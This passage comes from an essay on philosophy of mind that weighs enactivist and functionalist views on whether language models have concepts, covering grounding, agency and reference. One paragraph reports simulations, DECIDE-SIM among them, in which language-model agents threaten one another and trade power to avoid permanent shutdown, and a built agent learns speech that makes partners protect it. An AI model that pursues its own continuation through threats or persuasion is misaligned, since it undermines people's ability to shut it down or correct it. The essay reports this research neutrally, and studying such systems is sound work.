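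The argument shows that nobody has yet derived content from information, which is weaker than showing that nobody could. Many neuroscientists explain animal behaviour in terms of representations, such as a rat's map of its surroundings. Hutto and Myin can reply that these explanations would work as well if they mentioned only reliable variation. That is plausible for a frog snapping at prey, but less so for a rat taking a shortcut for the first time.

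In their 2015 article *The Natural Origins of Content*, Hutto and the philosopher Glenda Satne argue that content comes from social practices that hold people to standards, rather than from information. Suppose a child points at a raisin and says "fly", and her father says "No, that's a raisin." He is holding her to a standard that doesn't depend on how she happens to respond, and in time she will apply it herself. On this view, thoughts that can be true or false appear only where people have established shared ways of using words or other public symbols.

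### The gap between two kinds of mind

Critics object that this leaves a gap between minds without content and minds with it. To learn from her father's correction, the child apparently has to understand that he is talking about the thing in front of her and that she used the wrong word for it, and those thoughts already have content. If she needs content to join the practice, content can't come from the practice. The same difficulty arises for whoever first corrected someone else.

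Hutto and Satne's reply draws on the philosopher John Haugeland, who imagined creatures that tend to copy one another and react badly to any that behave differently. Neither tendency requires thinking about what is correct. A group of these creatures would settle into shared habits and enforce them, and its young would learn to behave like the others long before they could state a rule. Language and explicit standards could have grown gradually out of these shared habits.

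This seems to explain how a group could come to behave uniformly, but uniform behavior isn't necessarily correct. If everyone called raisins flies, they would all conform and still be wrong about the raisins. The practice must also include ways of checking, such as picking the thing up, that can show that everyone is wrong. So even if content is a social product, it seems to depend partly on individuals' own dealings with things.

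Heras-Escribano and colleagues try to narrow the gap between basic minds and thinking in words by attributing more abilities to basic minds. They work in ecological psychology, which holds that animals directly perceive affordances, or opportunities for action. For example, a doorknob looks graspable to someone with hands. After dealing with many doors, she knows in her body what to expect from them. They may swing towards her, swing away or slide, but they don't sink into the floor. This knowledge consists of tendencies to move and stand in certain ways. They call such skilled, wordless ways of finding patterns in the world "embodied concepts", and regard them as the missing link between basic minds and thinking in words.

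They also have some evidence against Prinz's view that concepts are copies of perceptual states belonging to particular senses. In sensory substitution experiments, a device turns a visual pattern, such as the way an approaching object expands in view, into vibrations on the skin. Participants could tell the patterns apart by touch as efficiently as by sight. This suggests that what people perceive when they see how to act need not belong to one sense, though it doesn't show that the same is true of concepts.

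It isn't clear that embodied concepts close the gap. If a door sank into the floor as a person went to push it, she would be surprised, which suggests that she had a mistaken expectation. But if expectations can be mistaken, they look like states with content, and Hutto and Myin would want to know where that content came from. If her expectation is only a readiness to push, it has no content, but it is also not yet a concept in the sense that matters for conceptual agents, because she can't use it to wonder whether the ancient Egyptians had doors.

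### Making sense together

When two people meet in a narrow corridor, they sometimes step aside in the same direction, then both step back and block each other again. Their attempts to get past each other briefly prolong an encounter that neither wants to continue. Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo, who introduced the idea of participatory sense-making in 2007, use this example to show that an interaction can have a pattern of its own that no participant intends. They extend sense-making, an organism's evaluation of its surroundings, to cases in which people make sense of a situation partly through the way they coordinate.

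An experiment by Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart shows how this could work. Two blindfolded people each moved a cursor along a line and felt a tap when it met a fixed object, the other person's cursor, or a decoy that copied the other cursor's movements at a distance. They had to click when they thought they had met the other person. Most of their clicks were right, although on any given contact they were no more likely to click for the cursor than for the decoy. They succeeded because two people who felt each other both turned back and so kept meeting, whereas someone who met the decoy turned back alone. Their success depended more on the interaction than on either person's judgement. However, telling a person from a decoy by touch requires much less than having the concept PERSON.

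Di Paolo, Elena Clare Cuffari and De Jaegher extended the idea to language in *Linguistic Bodies* (2018). They start from acts that one person can't complete alone. If a woman holds out a lime and her colleague takes it, she has given it to him. If he looks at it and says "too small", it turns out that she was asking his opinion. Each move leaves the other person something to complete. Speakers also use words to manage themselves, one another and the course of the conversation. In Chen and Chen's summary in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026), the book describes a speaker as personal but also constitutively social, because everyone's speech carries traces of other people's voices.

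This suggests an explanation of endogenous control, the ability to bring a concept to mind without a stimulus. A child learns to ask and answer questions with other people, and later does so on her own. The person who wonders in January where flies go would then be doing alone what she first learned to do in conversation. This explains how she can think about absent flies without assuming that she stores a symbol for them. But it ties this kind of thinking to language. If a crow can plan without having learned to converse, either it has no concepts or it gained control of them in another way.

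The theory in *Linguistic Bodies* isn't easy to turn into a test for machines. *Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (2026) is sympathetic to participatory sense-making but notes that such enactive ideas have been hard to model, measure or build into AI systems.

### From boxes to categories

Critics of enactivism often ask how an approach that works for concrete things such as corridors and doorknobs could explain abstract thought. Fuchs (2026), in *The experiential basis of concepts*, first draws on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argue that people understand abstract things through metaphors based on bodily experience. Fuchs then adds shared practice to the explanation.

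Fuchs's most developed example is the container. A baby's body takes things in and lets them out, and babies spend a lot of time putting things into boxes and taking them out again. This familiarizes them with a structure that has an inside, a boundary and an outside. A child who puts red balls in one box and blue balls in another has learned to sort things into kinds by moving them. When she later says "This ball is red", she is using words to place the ball in the category RED, much as she used to place it in a box by hand.

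Fuchs thinks that some principles of logic come from the same source:

- A ball is either in the box or outside it. Likewise, a statement is either true or not true, which is the law of excluded middle.
- If a small box is inside a large one, whatever is in the small box is also in the large one. Likewise, if all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, Socrates is mortal.

The second case shows how much structure a child could learn from boxes, since the inference holds whatever she puts in them. But the explanation may take for granted some of what it is meant to explain. A ball can get stuck half in and half out of a box, but nobody concludes from this that a statement can be half true. To use boxes as a model of logic, a person has to know which facts about boxes to ignore, and she can't learn that from the boxes alone.

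Containers also fit poorly with Fuchs's own view that ordinary concepts form around prototypes and allow degrees of deviation. The difference between a low, backless chair and a stool is one of degree, but a box doesn't contain things by degrees. A region of Gärdenfors's conceptual space, with a typical chair near the middle, fits this case better. Containers may explain the idea of belonging to a category, but not where people draw its boundary.

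Fuchs supports similar accounts of other concepts partly with the history of words. For example, "right" comes from a root meaning to move in a straight line or straighten up, and Fuchs connects justice with the bodily experience of standing upright and keeping one's balance. Although word histories are good evidence of how a concept arose, they are poor evidence of what it consists of now, since someone can understand justice well without knowing the history of the word or being able to stand.

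Fuchs accepts that metaphor can't fully explain abstract concepts, partly because of findings about the brain. The second stage of the account therefore treats abstract words as tools for taking part in social life. The concept GUILT still has a bodily side, a feeling of weight or impurity, but it also includes knowing what people do about guilt, such as reproaching someone, showing remorse or reconciling. A child learns this the way she learns "water" and "tower", by joining in something other people are already doing and attaching the words to it.

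Adding shared practice makes the theory much more believable, but it also makes the bodily part less important. If a person could learn what guilt involves entirely from how people treat one another, the feeling of weight might usually accompany the concept without being part of it. Fuchs thinks a concept with no basis in bodily experience would be empty. The argument for this is that symbols need grounding. They do, but shared practice is also outside the symbols, so the argument doesn't show that each thinker needs bodily experience of her own.

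### The case that language models share our concepts

If content comes from public standards for using words, a system that has learned those standards would seem to have content too. Radical enactivists can't object that a language model starts without inner meanings, because they think people start without them too. Something like correction also shapes the model, when training penalises its poor predictions and when people rate its answers.

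The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He still meant elms when he said "elm", because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell them apart. Much of what anyone means depends on other people in this way. Perhaps the word "elm" also refers to elms when a language model uses it, because the model learned the word from people who were familiar with the trees.

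On Fuchs's theory, the case for learning concepts from text is stronger for abstract concepts than for concrete ones. Reading about chairs is a poor substitute for sitting on them, but much of how people deal with guilt and democracy is in words, often written ones. The written record should therefore be richest for concepts such as DEMOCRACY, which are hard to explain as skills of moving and perceiving. It also contains many descriptions of things inside other things, from which a model could learn how containers work without handling a box.

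*Language Models Model Language* (2025) adopts the linguist Witold Mańczak's view that a language is the totality of its texts, with frequency as its organising principle. If so, a large enough collection of texts contains everything about the language, and critics who demand grounded meaning from language models would be imposing a requirement from their own theories. The paper attributes the models' faults to their modelling only language. Its account leaves open whether someone could master a language in this sense without using it to think about anything.

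Fuchs concludes that the text a language model produces is parasitic on the sense-making of the people who wrote its training data. That is true, but Putnam's use of "elm" was also parasitic on botanists, so dependence on others alone doesn't show that a model lacks concepts. A better argument is that Putnam took part in the practice of using the word. Someone could show him a beech and say "That isn't an elm", and he could accept the correction and adopt it as his own judgment, whereas training changes a model without giving it a reason to change.

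Enactivists who accept Hutto and Satne's reply to their critics will find it hard to use this argument. According to that reply, children also begin by conforming, before they can understand a correction as a reason, so training that merely shapes behaviour can be the first step towards content. Children go on to correct themselves and others, but language models now do that too, at least in the sense that they point out users' mistakes and revise their own answers. The difference between children and language models therefore has to lie in what it takes to be a participant in a shared practice.

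### Language as something people do

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) argue that the more sensational claims about language models rest on two false assumptions. One is that a language is a distinct and complete thing that someone could model as a whole. The other is that data can capture all of it. They think of language as an activity, which they often call "languaging", and it is never complete while people are still doing it. Texts also leave out most of what happens when people talk, such as gestures and tone of voice.

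One of the main examples is algospeak, the vocabulary people invent to get past automatic moderation on social media. Someone who fears that a platform will hide a post about suicide may write "unalive" instead. When the moderation software starts detecting the new word, people change it again. They do this because something matters to them, such as reaching others in the same trouble or keeping the audience that provides their income. A collection of texts records the words people chose but not the need that led them to keep changing those words.

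Algospeak is a good argument against the view that a language is the totality of its texts, because speakers change their language to do things the existing texts don't provide for. It is a weaker argument that models lack concepts. Next year's models will be trained on text that contains this year's words, and a model that can search the web may find them today. Human speakers don't know all of their language either. Children learn from a small, accidental sample of what people say, and a child who has never heard of dachshunds can still have the concept DOG.

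More importantly, Birhane and McGann claim that models lack three features of human language. People speak with their bodies, they take part in interactions they help to regulate, and their activity is precarious, meaning it would run down or fail without their continued effort. People can also lose something when a conversation goes wrong. Birhane and McGann conclude that language models in their present form can't be linguistic agents as humans are. Their examples of how models behave come from the ChatGPT of 2023, but their argument concerns how the systems are organised, so better answers wouldn't refute it.

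Other enactivists think that a model can take part in a shared practice without being an agent. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes prompting as participatory sense-making, in which the user and the model each influence what the other does next. On this account, the model has no intentions of its own, but the user lends it a direction that it amplifies, a process termed "agency-loaning". This is a fair description of many exchanges, but it implies that the concepts used in them belong to the user.

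### Barandiaran and Almendros on what a language model is

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024, updated in 2025 to cover newer systems) is the most thorough enactive analysis of language models. It uses a definition that Barandiaran had developed with Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, in which an agent is a system that does something by itself according to its own goals or norms. The definition has three conditions, and their standard example of a system that meets them is a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

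| Condition | How the bacterium meets it | What they find in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | It produces its own parts and the membrane that separates it from its surroundings | People build and maintain it, and its own activity doesn't produce or sustain it |
| Normativity | Sugar is good for it and poison is bad because of what it needs to keep going | Its goals come from outside, through the penalty that developers use in training |
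| Interactional asymmetry | It is the source of its own movement | It reacts to prompts, but partly meets the condition because its output shapes what it does next |

On individuality, they find it hard even to say what the individual would be. It might be the text passing through the network, the network's fixed values, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, makes the related point that a token-predicting network does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot.

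The condition differs from the demand for life because norms can come from a way of life as well as from metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros hold that a person is also an individual at another level, as a network of habits that sustain one another. A philosopher, for example, struggles over a sentence because she wants to make a good contribution, and she wants that because of the kind of person her past activity has made her.

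Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence about normativity is now dated. They say that a model never detects its own mistakes unless prompted, although it can often find them when asked. Developers have since trained many models to check their work as they go, and these models often catch errors without being asked. Barandiaran and Almendros can still object that the standard a model checks against came from its training. Their objection then rests, like Parthemore and Whitby's, on the fact that the model's own continued existence does not depend on meeting that standard.

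The condition of interactional asymmetry excludes things that merely happen to a system, even when they are good for it. A nurse may care for a patient as the patient would wish, but the nurse is the one acting. Barandiaran and Almendros think a basic model is mostly in the patient's position, because it acts in response to a prompt. But each token it produces becomes part of its input, so it can partly steer itself.

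Developers strengthen this effect when they turn models into what the industry calls agents by adding memory, having the models write and evaluate plans, connecting them to tools such as web browsers, and letting several of them work together. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the basic model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains some control of his life with notes and photographs. They accept that such additions make a system more of a source of what it does, but they argue that it still isn't an agent, because it has no norms or individuality of its own. In 2025 they thought it too early to say whether these systems could even perform as if they were agents. The systems now often finish long software tasks by themselves, so that doubt is out of date, but it wasn't part of the argument from the three conditions.

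They take language models seriously. They call a model an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can take part in a conversation and that mediates between its user and the people whose writing it was trained on. By their estimate, the training text for GPT-3 (2020) was equivalent to about two million books, as much as 4,000 people might read in their lifetimes. They describe this text as a kind of body, and the model as a library that talks. They think the comparison of models to "stochastic parrots", which produce likely strings of words without understanding them, is unfair both to parrots, which are agents, and to models, which can do far more than repeat.

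Barandiaran and Almendros's account also explains why a model's answers look purposeful. The people who wrote the training text had purposes, and the text keeps the structure those purposes gave it. Further training keeps the answers within limits that people find acceptable. In conversation, the user adds the sense that someone is there, as people do when they imagine talking to an absent friend, although they make up the friend's replies and the chatbot's come from outside. Barandiaran and Almendros regard the resulting conversation as a real experience, though only one participant is an agent.

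They argue that human and machine agency mix more closely when a model continually suggests the next words to someone who is writing. The writer may accept a sentence she would never have composed and rightly regard it as hers. They call this "midtended" agency, because the intention forms between the writer and the machine. If the sentence combines two concepts that she had never put together, the model has contributed to a new thought that belongs to at least one thinker, the writer.

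The implications for concepts depend on whether a conceptual agent has to be an agent in Barandiaran and Almendros's sense. If so, a language model can't be one, because there is nobody to call up the concepts its sentences express. But Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models can comfortably count as agents under theories that treat thinking as drawing inferences from representations. Their verdict follows from an embodied theory of mind, so it doesn't show that the theory is right.

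### Systems that remember and have something to lose

Chen and Chen turn Birhane and McGann's three features into criteria for any artefact. A system counts as a synthetic linguistic agent only if embodiment, participation and precariousness belong to the same continuing individual. A chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations meets none of these criteria in full. It may change what a user does, but the user's response doesn't change how the same continuing system behaves later. Personal assistants with lasting memory do meet the participation criterion. Hermes Agent, for example, stores notes and a user profile and rereads them in later sessions. Chen and Chen deny that it is embodied, because its history affects what it writes without giving it a body that limits its actions and bears their consequences.

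Chen and Chen find six existing systems that meet all three criteria. In one of them, DECIDE-SIM, four agents run by language models share a simulated environment, and each has a supply of power that shrinks every turn. An agent shuts down permanently when its power reaches zero. The agents can negotiate, threaten one another and transfer power. Chen and Chen also built their own agent, which learns which ways of speaking make a partner more willing to protect it. When they reset its simulated body after each encounter, its words still influenced the partner, but that influence no longer affected how long the agent could continue.

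These systems show that engineers can connect what a machine says with what happens to it afterwards. But the criteria are lenient, and a program that recommends news stories and learns from its readers' clicks meets the one for linguistic participation, because Chen and Chen count choosing stories as a linguistic act. Hardly anyone would credit that program with the concepts in the stories. The precariousness is also simulated, since the computer keeps running when an agent's power reaches zero, and many enactivists would say that a real agent has to be at risk itself.

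Memory may matter more than Chen and Chen's verdict on Hermes Agent suggests, because Barandiaran and Almendros allow that habits can make someone an individual. A person keeps her habits by acting on them, and they fade if she stops, but an assistant's notes stay on a disk whether it uses them or not. An engineer could make the notes decay unless the assistant acted on them, so that it would lose its way of working if it stopped. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a genuinely digital form of agency might still be possible, and that the organisation of a system's processes is what counts. They could therefore regard such an assistant as a step towards an individual with norms of its own. Someone who thinks that only a living body has anything to lose would disagree, because the assistant would lose nothing when its notes were deleted.

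## The opposing view that concepts need neither body nor life

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think that an AI assistant could have concepts even if nothing is at stake for it. In their view, having concepts depends on how a system's internal states are organised and how the system uses them. This is a form of functionalism, which holds that a mental state is defined by the job it does, just as anything that catches mice can be a mousetrap. If the job doesn't require flesh or metabolism, a computer might be able to do it.

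### Meaning from relations

Conceptual role theory holds that an internal state gets its meaning from its relations to other internal states. Logic provides the clearest cases. Suppose a machine has one state for "true", another for "false", and an operation that takes two of these states and produces one. If it produces "true" only when both inputs are "true", the operation is AND. The machine doesn't need to have come across anything in the world called "and".

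Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, suggest that a neural network could acquire such roles by learning. They model this on Church encoding, a technique from mathematical logic for making one system imitate another. In the usual version, TRUE is the rule "given two things, return the first", and FALSE is the rule "given two things, return the second". To work out "p AND q", one applies p to the pair (q, p). If p is TRUE, it returns the first member, q, so the answer is TRUE only if q is also TRUE. If p is FALSE, it returns the second member, which is p itself, so the answer is FALSE. Together the two rules behave exactly as TRUE and FALSE should, although neither rule is about truth.

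Piantadosi and Hill think many everyday concepts also depend on their relations to other concepts. A postage stamp need not look like the ones we picture. It could be made of glass, be too small to see or, among intelligent ants, be a scent. All of these would be stamps because, roughly, someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to get it delivered. STAMP therefore depends on PAYMENT, LETTER and DELIVERY. When credit cards became a way to pay, nobody had to learn separately that they could buy stamps with one.

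The theory also easily explains how people can reason about things that don't exist, which was a problem for Noë's account of concepts as skills of access. San Francisco has no king for people to have access to, but they can work out that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio, a grand old army post in the city. KING has enough connections with other concepts to support the inference.

Piantadosi and Hill respond to an argument by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable that two castaways use to exchange messages, and it learns to imitate their replies. It has never seen a coconut and couldn't pick one out, so Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't know what "coconut" means, and that the same is true of a system that learns only from text. Piantadosi and Hill reply that the octopus lacks part of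 the word's role, such as how coconuts look, but has other parts. Before anyone knew that water was H₂O, people also lacked part of the role of WATER, but the concept still had meaning.

Text can reveal these roles because people's concepts helped to produce it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to building a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which gravity produced. They think that we can tell whether a model has recovered the roles only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, since knowing its training data and objective isn't enough. They don't claim that models match human concepts perfectly, and they expect that perception and agency would enrich a model's concepts. Researchers disagree about even this moderate view. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers thought that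 a model trained only on text could gain a nontrivial understanding of language.

### Labels that connect what a thinker knows

Functionalists also have to explain what sort of organisation thinking requires, since the cells of a spreadsheet are related in many ways without amounting to a mind. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) gives a detailed answer for human beings. On this account, a concept is a label in working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about. Labels combine freely, much as words do, so people can reason with them. Each label also gives access to information in specialised systems, such as those for spatial layout, movement, and judging how good or bad something is.

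Suppose a woman wonders whether a new armchair will fit in her car. She brings the concepts CHAIR and CAR to mind, and they draw on what she knows about the objects' shapes and how she could turn the chair to get it through the door. She imagines loading it and concludes that it will fit. She may then notice that it would leave no room for her children, although she hadn't been thinking about them. She can store the conclusion as an ordinary belief and reason from it later without imagining the scene again. Shea compares this kind of thinking to a conductor who can call on any combination of improvising musicians but has to wait and hear how they respond to one another.

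Evidence from brain damage supports the distinction between the labels and the information they give access to. People with semantic dementia lose the information itself. Someone with this condition may not understand the word "cup", or know what to do with a cup when she sees one. People with semantic aphasia do badly on similar tests, but they still have much of the knowledge and struggle to find and use it. They do better when a tester gives them a cue.

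Shea's account is attractive here because it offers a mechanism for endogenous control. A person can combine labels without a stimulus, and the specialised systems then help her find out something new. Shea describes this mechanism in terms of representations and what they do, without requiring consciousness or life. But Shea leaves open what gives a concept its content. An enactivist could accept the whole mechanism and still say that the labels are about chairs and cars only because a living person deals with such things.

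In a review also called *Concepts at the Interface*, the philosopher Edouard Machery (2026) raises an objection that makes this gap harder to ignore. Thinking about cats can lead someone to think about poetry, so why does the information that CAT labels include her mental images of cats but not her knowledge of poetry? Machery argues that it doesn't help to say that only the images are about cats, because it isn't clear why a store of images or movements is about cats. The objection suggests that we can't fully say what labels do without a theory of content, though it doesn't show that there are no labels.

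In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea answers a question about language models by saying that "concept" is a theoretical term that people can define in more or less demanding ways. A less demanding definition might require only free recombination, and young children and some computer systems might meet it. A more demanding one might also require working memory, varied specialised systems, and the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. Shea thinks minds and machines may have these features to different degrees. On this view, a machine could have concepts in the less demanding sense and still lack much of what makes human thinking powerful. Shea considers the lack of this hybrid way of thinking a deep difference between people and current chatbots, but thinks engineers might add at least some of the missing features.

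This is a sensible way to avoid arguing over a word. It also makes the disagreement with enactivists more precise, because they think that without life or bodily activity, the other features on the list wouldn't belong to a thinker.

### A thinker that has never sensed anything

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues against the thesis that a being can think only if it has at some time been able to sense. He defines sensing broadly, to include any input from outside, any sensory experience, any picture-like representation and awareness of one's own body. A "pure thinker" is a being that thinks but has never had any of these, not even mental images.

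The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined something close to this. A man comes into existence floating in the air, unable to see anything and with his limbs apart so that they can't touch. Avicenna thought he would still know that he existed. He isn't quite a pure thinker, since he has senses that he happens not to be using. Chalmers therefore asks us to imagine an AI system without any senses that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The argument has three steps:

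1. We can conceive of such a thinker, at least on first reflection.
2. If we can conceive of something in this way, it is possible unless we find a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. No known theory of thought provides such a reason.

The third step needs the most argument, because research might show that thinking has a hidden nature that involves sensing, as it showed that water consists of H₂O. Chalmers considers several theories that could have this implication, including embodied and enactive ones, and gives a similar reply to each. He finds it plausible that some thinking consists partly in bodily action, which is a weak enactive thesis. He finds the strong thesis, that all thinking does, much less plausible because arithmetic doesn't seem to require the ability to move.

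This is a good argument against anyone who holds that every thought consists partly in movement. It is weaker against the view that a thinker must be alive, because Chalmers explicitly leaves aside arguments that thought requires biology. An enactivist can also reject the first step, because imagining a machine that "judges" that one plus one is two already assumes that the machine is a thinker and not a calculator. Since Chalmers imagines pure thinkers as conscious, they also aren't examples of concepts without consciousness.

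Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker would lack a lot, and considers what it would gain from the ability to read and write.

| Concepts | A pure thinker | A pure thinker that also exchanges text |
|---|---|---|
| TWO, AND, EXIST | Has them | Has them |
| I, THINK, CAUSE, TRUTH | Plausibly has them | Plausibly has them |
| OBAMA, WATER | Has only descriptions that might fit them | Can think about them as people do who have only read about them |
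| SPACE | Has a mathematical version | Arguably still lacks a full grasp |
| RED, LOUD, PAINFUL | Has at best a partial grasp | Still has only a partial grasp, through other people's words |
| WALKING, DANCING | Arguably has at best a theoretical grasp | Still lacks a full grasp |

Language matters most for particular things and substances. Thinking about Barack Obama requires some connection to him, and reading his name in many sentences provides one, because the use of the name goes back to the man. But a thinker that had only read about a colour such as red would be like Mary in her black-and-white room. It could use the word knowledgeably without fully understanding it.

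### Grounding a model without a body

Chalmers removes one obstacle to thought in language models but doesn't argue that they think. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue for a more basic claim, that some of a model's internal states are about the world. They start from a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that every entry leads only to other entries. A language model seems to be stuck in the same way, because it turns words into vectors (lists of numbers) and relates these to other vectors.

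Harnad proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this connects one internal item to another, and the sensory representation also needs something to connect it to the world. They call the connection that matters "referential grounding". Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, thinks they haven't solved the problem but agrees that this is the relevant kind of grounding. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a state has it if it meets two conditions:

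1. The state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information, and so gave it the function of carrying it.

The second condition makes error possible. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by doing so, and a heart that stops pumping fails at that function, whatever anyone thinks about it. Similarly, a state with the function of carrying information misrepresents the world when it fails to carry it.

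Language models meet the first condition through the people who wrote their training text. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend on what others have said, since few people have been near any. The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next token seems to be only about words. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on later training, in which developers reward accurate answers. An answer such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is accurate only if it matches the facts about Australia, so training tends to keep internal states that help the model answer correctly because they carry information about the world. One objection is that human raters reward whatever they believe, but this is less of a worry when a computer checks the results, for example by running a program the model has written.

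More tentatively, they argue that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so tracking the situation can be more efficient for a network than memorising the descriptions. Their main example is a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and came to track the state of the board.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account implies that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot to carry out, but what happens to the robot never changes the model. They conclude that the body adds nothing to the grounding of the model's states. But training a model on the success or failure of a robot's movements can give the model's states new functions.

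However, the two conditions are not hard to meet. The metal strip in a thermostat arguably meets them too, since engineers chose it because it carries information about temperature. This is compatible with the view of Coelho Mollo and Millière, who say that grounded states don't amount to understanding or a mind. They point out that some brain cells represent edges without knowing anything about edges. But if a thermostat's strip can meet the conditions, their argument alone can't show that a language model has concepts.

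### Sharing concepts through words

The philosopher Patrick Butlin takes a similar view of representation and argues that, to have concepts, a machine must also represent the right things and be able to recombine its representations as the Generality Constraint requires. In 2021 Butlin argued that GPT-3 failed the first requirement, because its only function was to continue text, but that a chatbot for diagnosing patients could meet it. The chatbot's function would concern rashes and fevers, and it would do its job well only if it represented these correctly.

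It would also have a use for recombination, because it would need to represent swelling in an ankle or an abdomen and apply what it knew about swelling to either. If a patient mentioned a rash, it might consider shingles before she did and choose a question to test the idea. This resembles endogenous control, since the patient's message didn't name the disease.

Butlin also argues that the chatbot could share our concept RASH, even though it has no skin. The argument relies on social externalism, the view that what people's concepts are about depends partly on how others in their community use words. Putnam's thoughts about elms are the standard example. A chatbot could likewise defer to people who know more, Butlin argues. Suppose it calls a drawing in marker pen a tattoo and a patient corrects it. If it then changes how it applies both the word and its internal representation, expert usage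 is guiding it, as it guides people. Its beliefs about tattoos would be very different from those of someone who had one, but people with very different beliefs can still share a concept.

Most current chatbots have had the kind of later training that GPT-3 lacked, and many people use them for medical questions. On Butlin's theory, they are therefore better candidates for having concepts than GPT-3 was. To have concepts, they would still need to be able to recombine their representations, not only the words they produce.

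### Whether roles can fix reference

Enactivists can object that a pattern of internal relations doesn't determine what any of the states are about. Suppose the logic machine has two states, X and Y, and its operation produces X when both inputs are X, and Y otherwise. The operation is AND if X means "true", but the same internal relations make it OR if X means "false", because "p or q" is false only when p and q are both false.

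A functionalist can answer that X means "true" if the machine asserts or acts on every sentence it marks with X. This seems right, but it appeals to how the machine uses its internal states, not just to how those states relate to each other.

WATER raises a similar problem. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that another substance fills its rivers and lakes. Two thinkers with identical internal states, one on each planet, would be thinking about different substances. So something outside the thinker must help fix reference, and functionalists respond to this in several ways. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, important for WATER but not for every concept. Chalmers and Butlin appeal to the linguistic community. So do the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen, whose argument *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises.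 They argue that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community in which his name has a history, and that a model that learned from that community's writing may inherit the reference.

Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to a different kind of history. They imagine an untrained model whose randomly chosen values happen to match a trained model's exactly. It would give the same answers, but they think its states wouldn't be about anything, because nothing had selected them for carrying information. If they are right, present organisation isn't enough for grounding, and the claim that concepts depend only on organisation and use must be amended to include how the organisation came about.

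This concession gives enactivists only limited support, because it shows that internal roles need a connection with the world but not that the connection has to run through the thinker's own body. Hutto and Myin would raise a different objection, that a history of selection leaves content undetermined, as in the case of the frog's snap. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that such worries are misguided if one treats a theory of content as a scientific theory that should explain behaviour. That reply is fair if the aim is to explain why a model makes mistakes, but it doesn't settle whether the model's state has one definite content that makes the state a mistake.

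### Whether anything has to matter to the thinker

The other main enactivist reply is that nothing matters to the machine. Noë argues that computers have no concerns, and Barandiaran and Almendros say that a language model's goals come from outside the model. In their view, an answer may be wrong by the developers' or the user's standards without being wrong for the model.

Functionalists can answer that being wrong doesn't depend on caring. A person can be wrong about how many windows a building has even if she doesn't care. A history of selection can likewise give a state a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets it now. Enactivists will say that the person can form idle beliefs only because other things in her life matter to her. But that is a further claim about what makes someone a thinker, and the possibility of error doesn't establish it.

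Another answer is that caring may itself be a matter of how a system is organised. Shea holds that human thinking draws on systems that evaluate possible actions and outcomes, but considers it unclear whether language models have anything similar. If caring is what such systems do, engineers could try to build machines that care. An enactivist would object that a machine can compute a value for an outcome without that outcome being good or bad for the machine. The functionalist then needs to explain what, beyond computing a value, makes an outcome good or bad for a system, or deny that a system needs this to have concepts.

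The disagreement is partly about what it means for a thinker to apply concepts "for itself". Functionalists can take it to mean that the system starts and directs its own thinking, as Butlin's chatbot does when it considers shingles. For enactivists, it also means that the system has a point of view from which its thinking can go well or badly. The functionalist reading is easier to test. It also allows a system to have concepts without a subject who uses them, which enactivists regard as a contradiction.

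### What the two sides agree on

Neither side thinks that a symbol has meaning by itself, or that fluent text is enough to show that a system has concepts. Piantadosi and Hill also agree with Parthemore that concepts can change with new knowledge, as WATER did when chemists discovered water's composition. Chalmers accepts that a system without senses would have an incomplete grasp of RED, as most enactivists would expect.

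They also agree that attaching a camera or a robot arm to a model doesn't give it a new understanding of the world if what happens to the equipment never affects the model. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting embodied systems are now those whose training links perception, action and success. They also ask whether, when a system combines a language model with memory and tools, the states with content belong to the model, the whole system or one of its parts. Barandiaran and Almendros ask much the same question when they look for an individual that could be an agent.

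Finally, enactivists and philosophers such as Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a system with concepts must be able to get things wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on an observer's interpretation. Both trace this standard to a history, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think training can supply it, whereas many enactivists think it has to come from the system's own efforts to keep itself going.

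## Whether a conceptual mind must be alive

An organism has to keep working to stay in existence, whereas a computer can be switched off for a year and still be the same computer. Many enactivists think this is why things matter to organisms and not to computers. They hold that a mind needs either life or an organisation very much like it, so a machine without either would have no concepts.

### From staying alive to meaning

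Jonas, Varela, Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo all contributed to the argument for this view, and Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, apply it to robots and computer programs. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A living thing is precarious, since it exists only as long as its own activity keeps it going.
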